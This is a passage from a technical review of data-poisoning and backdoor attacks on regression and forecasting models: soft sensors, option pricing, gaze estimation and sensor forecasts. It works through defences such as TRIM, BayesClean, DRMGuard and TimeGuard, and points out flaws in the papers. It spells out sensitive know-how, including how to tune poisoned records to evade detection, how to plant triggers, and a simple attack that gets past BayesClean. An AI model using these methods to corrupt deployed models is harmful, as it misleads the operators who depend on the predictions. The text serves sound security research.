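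The trade-off is steeper in larger datasets, where one record has little leverage. For example, a soft sensor might have five parameters and be trained on 270 honest laboratory values. To shift its viscosity estimate by 1 unit under one typical operating condition, an attacker could add one value that is wrong by 55 units, 27 values wrong by 3 units each, or 221 values wrong by about 1.24 units each. If honest values scatter around the model by 2 units, an error of 1.24 would not stand out, but the attacker would have to supply 45% of the training data.

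### Putting a price on detection

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues turned this trade into an optimisation problem in January 2026. Their attacker chooses the poisoned records $D_p$ to maximise

$$\alpha\,\mathcal L(D_{val},w^*)-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal R(D_p)$$

Here $w^*$ contains the weights that the victim's training produces, $\mathcal L(D_{val},w^*)$ is the resulting loss on clean validation data, and $\mathcal R$ is the risk of detection. The attacker sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. (Other papers use $\alpha$ for the ratio of poisoned to clean records, which is unrelated.) At $\alpha=1$ the attacker ignores the risk, as in earlier attacks, and lower values make the attack stealthier.

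Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rejected the obvious measure of risk, the squared distance between the false records and the clean regression line. In the toy data, the damage from a false target also grows with the square of its error, so whichever of damage and risk has the larger weight would outweigh the other at every distance. The best false record would then sit either at the edge of the permitted range or on the line, where it does no damage.

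They instead make two copies of the clean model, shift one up and the other down by the standard deviation of the clean residuals, $\sigma$, and multiply the false records' losses under the two copies. For a single record with an error of $e$, this gives

$$\mathcal R=\frac{(e^2-\sigma^2)^2}{4}$$

The risk is zero one standard deviation from the line. At two standard deviations it is nine times as high as on the line itself, and at three it is 64 times as high. Because it eventually grows with the fourth power of the error, it overtakes the damage, and the best record lies somewhere in between. (The paper describes the term as penalising records near the shifted lines. The formula does the reverse and draws them there.)

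The formula gives odd results for batches of several records because it averages each loss over the batch. If half the batch lies on the upper line and half on the lower one, the calculated risk is four times as high as if every record lay on the clean line. Each record is still as inconspicuous as it would be in a batch entirely on the upper or lower line. The formula may therefore lead the attacker to avoid some good stealthy attacks, such as raising one end of a line while lowering the other.

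The risk term also omits two things that a defender might check. It does not depend on how unusual a record's features are, so an attacker can use high-leverage records without raising it, as long as the targets stay near the clean prediction. It also does not increase with the number of false records. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify this by assuming that the defender sets detection thresholds using clean data.

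### Why the two terms need a common scale

When damage and risk differ greatly in size, changing $\alpha$ tends to alter the attack abruptly rather than gradually. In a synthetic example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that the poisoned records were outliers at $\alpha=1$ but were already among the genuine records at $\alpha=0.6$. They therefore divide the risk by the highest value it reaches in a trial attack with $\alpha=1$, and the damage by the model's loss just before the current batch of poison is added.

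The toy data reproduce the effect. Suppose the honest records scatter around the same clean line with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker chooses the target of one false record at a feature value of 2, with an error of at most 2. Up to that limit, the best error satisfies

$$e^2=\sigma^2+c\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is 0.047 without the rescaling and 1.32 with it.

| $\alpha$ | Best error, unscaled | Best error, rescaled | Rise in MSE, rescaled |
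|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.074 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1.82 | 0.156 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.188 |

At $\alpha=0.3$ the attacker more than halves the error in the false record but does about 80% less damage. These figures depend on the scatter and the permitted range, so an $\alpha$ of 0.3 does not give the same degree of stealth in every dataset. The degree of stealth can also change during an attack, because the attacker divides the damage by a loss that grows with each batch.

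### Gradients without the large matrix

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use reverse-mode differentiation, which traces a false record's effect back through a limited number of training steps, to avoid solving equations with a large matrix. Muñoz-González and colleagues used the same technique against classifiers in 2017.

Each training step changes the weights by $-\eta g_t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the gradient of the training loss. The attacker runs all the steps and then works backwards, carrying a vector $v$ that measures how much a change in the weights at that point would change the attacker's objective. At each step, the attacker updates the gradient $d$ for the false record $x_p$, and then $v$:

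$$d\leftarrow d-\eta\left(\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial x_p}\right)^{\!\top}v,\qquad v\leftarrow v-\eta H_t v$$

$H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives, but the attacker can compute $H_tv$ without writing the matrix out. The rest of the search resembles Jagielski and colleagues' attack, except that the attacker starts from unaltered copies of training records and optimises them in batches, fixing each batch's values before starting the next.

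The networks in the tests were small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 8 units. For the loan data, that makes 3,121 parameters, so a full matrix of second derivatives would have taken up only about 39 megabytes. The tests show that the method works despite unfinished training, but they provide little evidence about networks with millions of parameters.

### The experiments

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked linear models on four datasets and neural networks on two of them, the loan and heart-disease data.

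| Data | Training records | Features | Records per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 | 38 |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 57 |
| Boston housing | 253 | 13 | 19 |
| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 | 617 |

They replaced clean records with poisoned ones, raising the poisoning rate from 0 to 45% in steps of 7.5 percentage points. They therefore did not test attacks as small as the 2% that Müller and colleagues tried on warfarin doses. Each result is an average over ten random splits of the data into training, validation and test sets.

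Without a defence, test error rose with $\alpha$, so stealthier attacks did less damage. The networks had larger errors under attack than the linear models, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take as a sign that networks are more vulnerable.

They then measured the defence gain for TRIM, Huber regression and Sever. Even at $\alpha=1$, with no attempt at stealth, some of these defences reduced the error only at poisoning rates below about 15% and increased it at higher rates. At $\alpha=0.1$, most of them had a negative gain, meaning the owner would have done better without them. The results for neural networks were similar, though on the loan data the defences generally did worse for networks than for linear models.

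Huber regression did badly at every level of stealth on all the datasets except the appliance data. That dataset has by far the most records per feature, which fits the pattern in the experiments by Weerasinghe and colleagues and again suggests that leverage is the reason.

Huber regression may have done poorly partly because of the experimental set-up. The undefended linear models trained for only 30 to 70 steps, while Huber regression could take up to 10,000. Stopping early restrains the weights much as a ridge penalty does. On the loan data, 30 steps fit about 96% of an effect in a direction where the features have a variance of 1, but only 26% where the variance is 0.1. Huber regression had no comparable restraint, so it may have fitted noise that the undefended models stopped too early to fit.

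### The point where honest records fit worse

Most of these defences rely on poisoned records having larger errors than clean ones under the fitted model. *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the 2026 paper, defines a model's "poisonability" as the number of poisoned records at which this stops being true because the two groups have the same average error.

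For identical false records and clean data without noise, the one-record formula gives a simple answer. The two mean squared errors are equal when

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{n}{h}}$$

where $n$ is the number of clean records and $h$ is the leverage of one false record. In the toy data, $k$ is about 2.9, so three false records are enough. The size of their errors drops out of the calculation, which means that making the false values more extreme doesn't bring the defender any closer to a warning.

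If the false records have average leverage and the model has $p$ parameters, the ratio of false to clean records at this point is $1/\sqrt p$. The Boston housing model has 14 parameters, which gives a poisoning rate of 21%. Noise in the clean records lowers the threshold, especially when the false values are only slightly wrong. This estimate is rough because the attack's records aren't identical, but it helps explain why the defences tended to break down at poisoning rates between 15% and 30%.

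### Handicapped defences

The comparison put the defences at a disadvantage at low poisoning rates. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues had TRIM, Sever and Proda discard 40% of the records at every poisoning rate, because the attacks went up to 45%. At a rate of 7.5%, a defence that found every poisoned record would still have discarded 35% of the genuine ones.

Discarding the worst-fitting records reduces accuracy more than discarding the same number at random, because random noise helps determine which records the method keeps. For least trimmed squares, which is TRIM without a penalty, trimming 40% of clean data multiplies the variance of the coefficients by nearly eight, according to the standard large-sample formula for normally distributed noise. Keeping a random 13% of the data would give about the same variance.

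This matters more when there are fewer records per feature. By the same formula, trimming 40% of unpoisoned data would raise the test error by about a third on a dataset the size of the Boston housing set, but by only about 1% on one the size of the appliance set. These are rough figures for models trained to completion, and real house prices aren't normally distributed. Still, the 40% setting alone should account for some of the negative gains at low poisoning rates, however skilled the attacker is.

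A fairer test would let each defence determine how much data to remove. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved their guarantee for a version of Sever with no fixed removal quota, so that version might remove nothing from clean data.

Proda was at a greater disadvantage because it fits models to small groups of records, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used groups of five to save time. Five records are too few to determine the 14 parameters of the Boston housing model or the 89 of the loan model.

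Even so, the defences can fail at high poisoning rates. In a synthetic example with one feature, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of false records, and it still began to miss some at a poisoning rate of about 24%.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't require the owner to guess the poisoning rate. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. For each record, the model supplies a mean prediction $\mu_*$ and a variance:

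$$\sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{\hat\beta}+x_*^\top\Sigma\,x_*$$

The fraction $1/\hat\beta$ is the estimated noise in the targets, and the other term is the uncertainty in the prediction at features $x_*$ that comes from uncertainty about the weights. BayesClean is meant to accept records close to the mean prediction, flag those further out for inspection, and reject the rest. In the experiments, the flagged records were removed too.

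BayesClean estimates the noise level from the training data, so more data can make the model less certain, which could not happen if the noise level were fixed in advance. Poisoned records that follow a different pattern leave larger residuals, which raise the noise estimate and widen the accepted band. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that the model's uncertainty is a more robust guide than its errors when there is a lot of poison.

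That reasoning is weakest for the stealthiest attacks. The simplest regression model predicts the same number for every record. If the honest targets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 45% of the records are false, each with a target of 1, the standard deviation of the whole set falls to 0.89. Poison widens the band only when it lies far enough from the honest mean, here more than about 1.35 away.

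With many records and a weak prior, $\sigma_*$ is approximately the ordinary standard deviation of the residuals multiplied by $\sqrt{1+h}$, where $h$ is the record's leverage. BayesClean is then close to the old practice of deleting records that lie more than a fixed number of standard deviations from the fit. The adjustment allows slightly larger residuals for high-leverage records, although leverage already makes their residuals smaller.

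BayesClean did about as well as other defences against aggressive attacks at low poisoning rates. It did better than most of them once the rate passed 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks, and its gain varied less across poisoning rates. On the synthetic data, it still removed the false records at a 30% poisoning rate, where TRIM failed. It also helped in many of the tests on neural networks, even though it uses a linear model to choose which records to remove. However, every defence often had negative gains on neural networks.

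DUTI, which uses trusted measurements to correct targets, also did well, except on Boston housing. There it had only eight trusted records for a model with 14 parameters. It had 296 trusted records on the appliance data.

### A rule that rejects perfect records

The printed rule for BayesClean has a problem. In both the text and the pseudocode of the paper, BayesClean accepts a record if

$$|y|\le|\mu_*+c_1\sigma_*|$$

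with $c_1=0.5$ in the experiments. Suppose the prediction is −2 and the standard deviation is 1. The right-hand side is then 1.5, so the rule doesn't accept a record with a target of −2, which agrees exactly with the prediction. It does accept a target of 1, which is three standard deviations away.

The cutoff for outright rejection uses the same formula with a constant of 1.5, so it is 0.5 in this example. A record with a target of −1 is therefore both accepted and rejected, although the paper describes the two groups as separate.

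This is probably a notation error. The paper describes the idea as rejecting points outside a confidence interval, which would mean comparing $|y-\mu_*|$ with $c_1\sigma_*$. The results also suggest an error, because BayesClean was competitive at low poisoning rates, while the printed rule should have ruined the model even without poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues standardised their data, so many predictions would be negative, and the printed rule would discard the best-fitting records around those predictions.

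An interval of half a standard deviation on each side would contain only 38% of normally distributed clean records, so BayesClean would discard the other 62%, more than competing defenses did. But it would lose much less accuracy than TRIM, because it trims once, around a model fitted to all the data, which raises the variance of the coefficients by only about 20%. TRIM repeatedly reselects records and refits the model.

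Because BayesClean trims only once, the model also stays close to its starting point, which could account for some of the method's stable gains. In the constant-only model, with 45% of the targets falsely set to 1, the undefended prediction is 0.45 instead of 0. BayesClean with the interval rule removes every false record, but the interval is centred on the poisoned prediction, so most of the honest records it keeps are also too high, and the new prediction is 0.42. TRIM, set to discard 40%, does far worse because it ends up keeping the false records.

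### An attacker who knows about BayesClean

No experiment in the paper uses an attack designed against BayesClean. Such an attack could be simple. In the constant-only model, lowering the false targets from 1 to 0.75 puts them just inside the accepted interval.

| False target | Prediction, no defence | Prediction, TRIM discarding 40% | Prediction, BayesClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
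| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

(The correct prediction is 0. The figures assume a very large training set and the interval version of BayesClean's rule.)

With the smaller falsification, BayesClean keeps all the false records and discards most of the genuine ones. Compared with the larger falsification, it does less damage to an undefended model but 1.5 times as much to a defended one. A real regression model has features, so the attacker would have to estimate the interval at each of them. An attacker with the full training data could do that by running BayesClean.

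Diakonikolas and colleagues set a better example in one of their tests on drug-design data, where they chose the attack's settings to raise Sever's error as much as possible. The error stayed fairly small. The 2026 attack would be a natural starting point for a similar test of BayesClean.

An attacker might not need to invent any values. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) attack Bayesian models by deleting some genuine records and duplicating others. Each record gets a whole-number weight, where 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it alone and 3 makes it appear three times. The attacker picks a false conclusion, expressed as a probability distribution over the model's parameters, and looks for the weights that bring the distribution the victim infers closest to it. The attack limits the total number of changes and the number of copies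 of any one record.

The gradient for each record's weight compares how probable the record is, on average, under the victim's current beliefs and under the false conclusion. The attacker benefits from duplicating records that are more probable under the false conclusion and deleting those that are less probable. If the weights didn't have to be whole numbers, the problem would have no misleading local optima, so gradient steps would lead towards the best attack. In practice, the attacker rounds the weights at the end or changes one record at a time.

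Carreau and colleagues found that deleting or duplicating about 10% of the records could significantly shift a Bayesian linear regression. The attacker can also leave most of the model's other conclusions nearly unchanged. The researchers assumed that the victim isn't looking for an attacker, and they didn't test the attack against BayesClean. BayesClean checks only the records it receives, so it can't restore deleted ones, and it would miss duplicates close to the fitted line. A search for exact copies would catch the duplicates, and gaps in a regular series of measurements might reveal the deletions.

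### From these tests to a plant

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attacker knows everything except the defence, and the victim trains for the same number of steps, at the same learning rate, as the attacker used in planning the attack. An outsider who planned for 30 steps might get a weaker result against a model trained for 3,000. Stealth probably depends even more on inside knowledge than damage does, because an attacker who hides poisoned points one standard deviation from the clean regression line must know where that line is.

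The attacked models also had no ridge penalty, because the one chosen with clean data was too small to matter. An owner who chose the penalty after the poisoning, by testing on a few trusted records, might pick a much larger one. Carnerero Cano's thesis found that penalties tuned this way helped classifiers resist poisoning.

None of the four datasets comes from a plant. The appliance data are the closest because they include sensor readings, but they come from a house. The risk term also leaves out the conservation laws that false readings in a plant would have to satisfy. A defence that examines features, such as N-LID, might find some of the false records too, since the attack doesn't penalize unusual features. The 2026 experiments didn't include such a defence.

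Repeat measurements could be an even bigger problem for the attacker. The risk term compares a false record with the scatter around the model, which for a soft sensor includes model error as well as laboratory error. Suppose the model is typically wrong by 2 units and two laboratories usually agree to within 0.3. TRIM or BayesClean would treat a laboratory value falsified by 2 units as ordinary, but a second analysis of the same sample would expose it.

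## Backdoors that leave ordinary predictions intact

An attacker who needs wrong predictions only at certain moments can hide the attack from accuracy tests. In the toy data, where five honest records lie on a line with a slope of 0.5, a false record at (2, −1) raised the MSE on the honest records from 0 to 0.1875. Suppose each record also has a status flag, perhaps for a bypass valve that the plant rarely opens. The flag is 0 in the honest records, and the attacker sets it to 1 in the false one. Least squares can then fit all six records exactly, with a slope of 0.5, a constant of 0 and a coefficient of −2 for the flag. The MSE on the honest records stays at 0, but predictions are 2 too low whenever the flag is 1.

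Routine validation would miss this backdoor, because the model predicts correctly for every test record in which the valve is shut. The false record also has a residual of zero, so TRIM would keep it.

In exchange, the attacker needs access to the training data and later to the model's input, which here means opening the valve or faking its signal. If the trigger occurs by itself, the attacker can wait for it instead of changing the input.

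A backdoor in a linear model can only shift predictions by a fixed amount, whereas a neural network can learn to ignore the rest of the input when the trigger appears. The studies below all examine attacks on neural networks.

### A pricing network with one false region

*Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* attacks a network that prices a type of put option. The option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price but becomes worthless if the market price falls to a set barrier. The network imitates a slower pricing program, and its five inputs are the barrier, the fixed selling price, the time left, the volatility and the interest rate.

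The attacker adds 2,000 records with prices 1.5 times the correct value to 200,000 correct records. All the false records come from one small region, where each input lies within a particular tenth of its range. A test set of 10,000 random cases would probably contain none from that region. The attacker also adds correctly priced records just outside the region. A network tends to fit a smooth surface, so the false records can also raise its predictions nearby, and the correctly priced records are meant to prevent this.

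The experiments used two regions, each centred on a different volatility. An attack succeeded on a test case from its region if the predicted price was 1.4 to 1.6 times the true price.

| Region | False records | Correct records around them | MSE on ordinary cases | Success in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0.0307 | 0.4% |
| First | 2,000 | 0 | 0.0399 | 97.0% |
| First | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.0315 | 96.5% |
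| Second | 2,000 | 0 | 0.0291 | 95.2% |
| Second | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.0372 | 84.9% |

The paper's results don't support its claim that the surrounding records are necessary for the attack to succeed. In the first region, the attack worked just as well without them, and adding them only brought the ordinary error back down. In the second region, they weakened the attack and raised the ordinary error. The paper gives no error ranges, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

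The trigger here is a state of the market. An attacker could wait until most of the inputs were within the trigger's ranges, then use fake bids to push the volatility into range too.

The paper's defence searches for inputs where the network and the pricing program disagree most. Of 15,847 such points, six had more than 1,000 training records nearby, and all six were in or next to the false region. Large errors there are suspicious because the network had so many examples to learn from. The correct records that the attacker added made the region easier to find by making it more crowded. Deleting the records near these points removed 1,823 of the 2,000 false records and only 24 legitimate ones. But the defence needs a program that can give the right answer for any input, and a plant has no such program for viscosity.

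### Forecasts that follow a planted pattern

A forecasting model's targets are later readings from the same sensors that supply its inputs. Someone who falsifies a stretch of readings therefore controls both the features and the targets of some training records. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BackTime*, used this to plant a backdoor in networks that predict the next 12 readings of many variables from the last 12. The attacker proceeds as follows:

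1. Train an ordinary forecasting network and find the moments it predicts worst, which turned out to be the easiest to poison.
2. Choose the variables to attack and measure how similar their slower movements are, since a trigger that works on one sensor will probably work on a similar one.
3. Build a second network that writes a trigger four readings long, based on the readings just before it and within a size limit.
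4. Overwrite the data at the chosen moments with the trigger, followed immediately by a seven-reading target pattern, such as a rise and fall.
5. Alternate between training the forecasting network on the altered data and improving the triggers.

The victim trains on the altered series. When the attacker later writes a trigger into the latest readings, the forecast should follow the target pattern. The attacker has to compute the trigger before the true readings arrive, so the trigger can depend only on past data.

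Lin and colleagues poisoned 3% of the time points in 30% of the variables. The share of altered data may be larger, because each chosen time point requires 11 false readings in a row. If the 3% counts only the chosen points and the runs of false readings don't overlap, a third of the affected variables' history is false.

They tested the attack on three road-traffic datasets, one weather dataset and one dataset from electricity transformers. The table gives mean absolute errors, averaged over three kinds of network. The last two columns show the distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

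| Data | Ordinary error, no attack | Ordinary error, poisoned | Distance from pattern, no attack | Distance from pattern, poisoned and triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 15.49 |
| Transformers (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.41 |

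On the first traffic dataset, the poisoned networks followed the attacker's pattern about as closely as they forecast real traffic. Much of this effect didn't depend on the elaborate trigger, since random triggers achieved three quarters of the reduction in distance from the attacker's pattern, bringing it down to 21.99. Poisoning also made ordinary weather forecasts a third more accurate, which is odd, so the figures may be quite noisy.

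*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to much longer forecasts of up to 720 steps. In most of its tests, the network predicts 96 steps from the previous 96, and the target pattern is a hump that covers the first 52. The attacker poisons 10% of the training examples, including some whose true future already resembles the hump. Most are those whose future resembles it least, which forces the network to rely on the trigger. The attacker splits the trigger between the two variables that seem to influence the forecast most, with 14 readings in each, and places each part at the delay where that variable best predicts the target. Training then alternates between the network and the trigger, with extra weight on predicting the hump correctly.

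Across seven datasets and six kinds of network, BadTime's triggered forecasts differed from the attacker's pattern by an average of 0.288, compared with 0.673 for BackTime and about 0.72 with no attack. Ordinary error rose by only 0.7%. BadTime has an advantage in this comparison, though, because Xiang and colleagues assume that the victim outsources training to a platform the attacker runs. This lets the attacker change the training procedure, whereas BackTime's attacker can change only the data.

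Later work gives attackers more control over timing. In *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the trigger encodes where in the forecast the attacker's pattern should appear, and this position can differ between variables.

### Why searching class by class doesn't carry over

Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence for classifiers, searches once per class for the smallest change that would make the model put every image in that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change is probably a trigger.

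A model that estimates where someone is looking outputs two angles instead of a class. Trying every pair of whole-degree angles from −30 to 30 would take 3,721 searches. The attacker's target would also be harder to identify than a single class, because neighbouring directions need similar changes.

*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* identifies another difference between regression models and classifiers. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a few neurons can determine its output. A regression network usually outputs a weighted sum over its whole last hidden layer, and every neuron there contributes to the backdoor. Deleting suspicious neurons therefore does little to remove the backdoor. After fine-pruning, a defence of this kind, gaze estimates for triggered images were still wrong by 16.8 degrees, compared with 15.9 degrees with no defence.

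### Searching for a change that makes outputs agree

The paper's own defence, DRMGuard, doesn't need to guess the attacker's target. If a trigger forces one fixed output, then all triggered images must give nearly the same output, whatever it is. DRMGuard therefore looks for a small change to the images that makes the model's outputs agree, by minimising

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}_i\big(f_j(x_i')\big)+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_1+\lambda_2 r_f$$

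Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ trusted images, $x_i'$ is the altered version, and $f_j$ is the $j$-th of the model's $d$ outputs. The first term is small when the outputs agree, and the second is small when the images change little. The term $r_f$ measures whether the altered images also produce similar activations in the network's last hidden layer, as triggered images did in every backdoored model examined. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative importance of the terms.

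On its own, the search tends to erase the eyes, because a gaze model gives similar outputs for every face when the eyes are hidden. To prevent this, DRMGuard spreads the search over the rest of the image. It reports a backdoor if a very small change makes the outputs agree.

The tests covered two tasks, gaze direction and head pose, with two datasets each. For each attack or dataset, DRMGuard classified ten backdoored models and ten clean ones. On the main gaze dataset, its accuracy was 95% against each of four attacks. For one attack tested on all four datasets, its accuracy was 95% and 70% on the gaze datasets, and 100% and 85% on the head pose datasets. On the gaze dataset with 70% accuracy, it wrongly flagged four of the ten clean models.

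To compare DRMGuard with Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE, which are classifier defences, the researchers adapted those two methods so that they could optimise the target output. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. DRMGuard scored 1.000, FeatureRE 0.599 and Neural Cleanse 0.379, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. However, Neural Cleanse scored 0.94 against one of the four attacks.

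DRMGuard has a smaller lead in repairing a model. It cut the error on triggered images from 15.9 to 3.3 degrees, but retraining the model for a while on trusted images cut it to 4.3. DRMGuard is also sensitive to its settings. Lowering $\lambda_2$ from 800 to 600 made it flag half of the clean gaze models as backdoored. The head-pose tests used a value of 100, so a defender would have to find a suitable value for a new task.

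In *SecureGaze*, Du, Jia and Liu (2025), members of the same team, tested a physical trigger. They stuck white tape on the faces of four volunteers, and the backdoored model's estimates moved to within two degrees of the attacker's chosen direction. Their improved defence distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 92.5% accuracy on one dataset and 94.5% on another. They also designed an attack against this defence that makes the last hidden layer's outputs for triggered images less similar. At its strongest setting, the attack cut the defence's accuracy to 67.5%, but the backdoor then missed its target by 10.8 degrees instead of 1.5.

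An attacker might do better with a backdoor that scales or shifts predictions instead of forcing a fixed output. The option backdoor multiplies each price by 1.5, and the toy backdoor subtracts 2 from every prediction. Predictions with such a trigger vary as much as before, or more, so a search for triggers that make predictions agree should miss it. Du and colleagues didn't test this kind of backdoor.

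### Defending forecasts

Forecasting backdoors have this property, since BackTime adds its pattern to the last genuine reading. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 classifier defences to forecasting and found that most barely helped. Some defences inspect a whole stretch of data, but most of the variables in it are clean. Others look for records that the network learns unusually fast or slowly, but poisoned stretches soon had about the same training error as clean ones.

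TimeGuard assesses each variable separately. It trains a network to reconstruct the past from the future and rates stretches where this works well as more reliable, because the planted link runs only from trigger to pattern. It rates stretches that closely resemble one another as less reliable, since a backdoor needs many similar examples. Training starts on the highest-rated fifth or less of the data and gradually extends to half.

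Against BackTime on the first traffic dataset, TimeGuard raised the distance between triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, while ordinary error rose by 2.5%. The best adapted defence reached only 22.4 and needed trusted data. But on the transformer data, TimeGuard barely beat that defence (1.44 against 1.42) and raised ordinary error by 14%. These scores measure distance from the attacker's pattern, not from the true values, so a triggered forecast could still be badly wrong after a successful defence.

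Nguyen and colleagues also tested an attacker that adapted by making the poisoned stretches less alike and easier to reconstruct backwards. This reduced TimeGuard's distance from 39.3 to 30.6, which is still twice the distance of 15.3 without a defence.

An owner who receives a finished model may not have its training data. Xiang and colleagues tested how much of BadTime's effect such an owner could remove by retraining the model on clean data. Retraining with 5% of the original amount of data removed 18% to 52% of the effect, and retraining with half removed 86% to 95%. Error on ordinary predictions stayed close to normal throughout, so the owner couldn't use it to judge how much of the backdoor was left.

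The European Space Agency has turned this problem into a public competition. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes 45 backdoored models of real spacecraft telemetry, each of which copies a hidden trigger into its forecast. More than 200 teams tried to reconstruct the triggers. The organisers first tested models with patterns they had chosen in advance, according to *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2025). That didn't scale, so they adapted Neural Cleanse as the competition's baseline, but it recovered triggers only roughly and needed manual tuning.

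### Reaching the same sensors twice

This kind of backdoor is most plausible in forecasting models, because an attacker who controls one sensor can put both the trigger and the false target value into the training data, then reproduce the trigger once the model is in use. A soft sensor is harder to attack this way because its target values come from laboratory measurements. However, a laboratory analyst could falsify the results for only those batches made under some rare condition, then wait for that condition to recur.

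The published attacks still require a lot of control over the data or the training. In a network of 300 road sensors, an attacker using BackTime's settings would have to control 90 sensors at once, both in the training data and at prediction time. A BadTime attacker needs to control only two variables at prediction time, but also runs the training. In the spacecraft models, the trigger lasts 75 readings at ten-minute intervals, or twelve and a half hours. Kotowski and colleagues altered a segment equal to a thirtieth of the full dataset but half of the data they used to update the model. They consider it realistic that an attacker could spoof telemetry, intercept it or alter it on a server, and they point out that regular retraining gives the attacker repeated chances.

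Retraining can also remove a backdoor once the false records are too old to be included in the training data, so the attacker has to use the backdoor before then or keep adding false records.

Anyone who can falsify live readings could also try evasion, which requires no poisoning. The main experiments on BackTime and BadTime compare these attacks with other backdoors and with unpoisoned models on ordinary inputs, so they don't show how much further a planted trigger moves a forecast than an equally large false reading would. For an outsider who has hacked a few sensors, evasion may well be easier. A backdoor makes more sense for a contractor who trains the model or a company that supplies its data, since either could plant the trigger during ordinary work and might need to alter only a few readings later.
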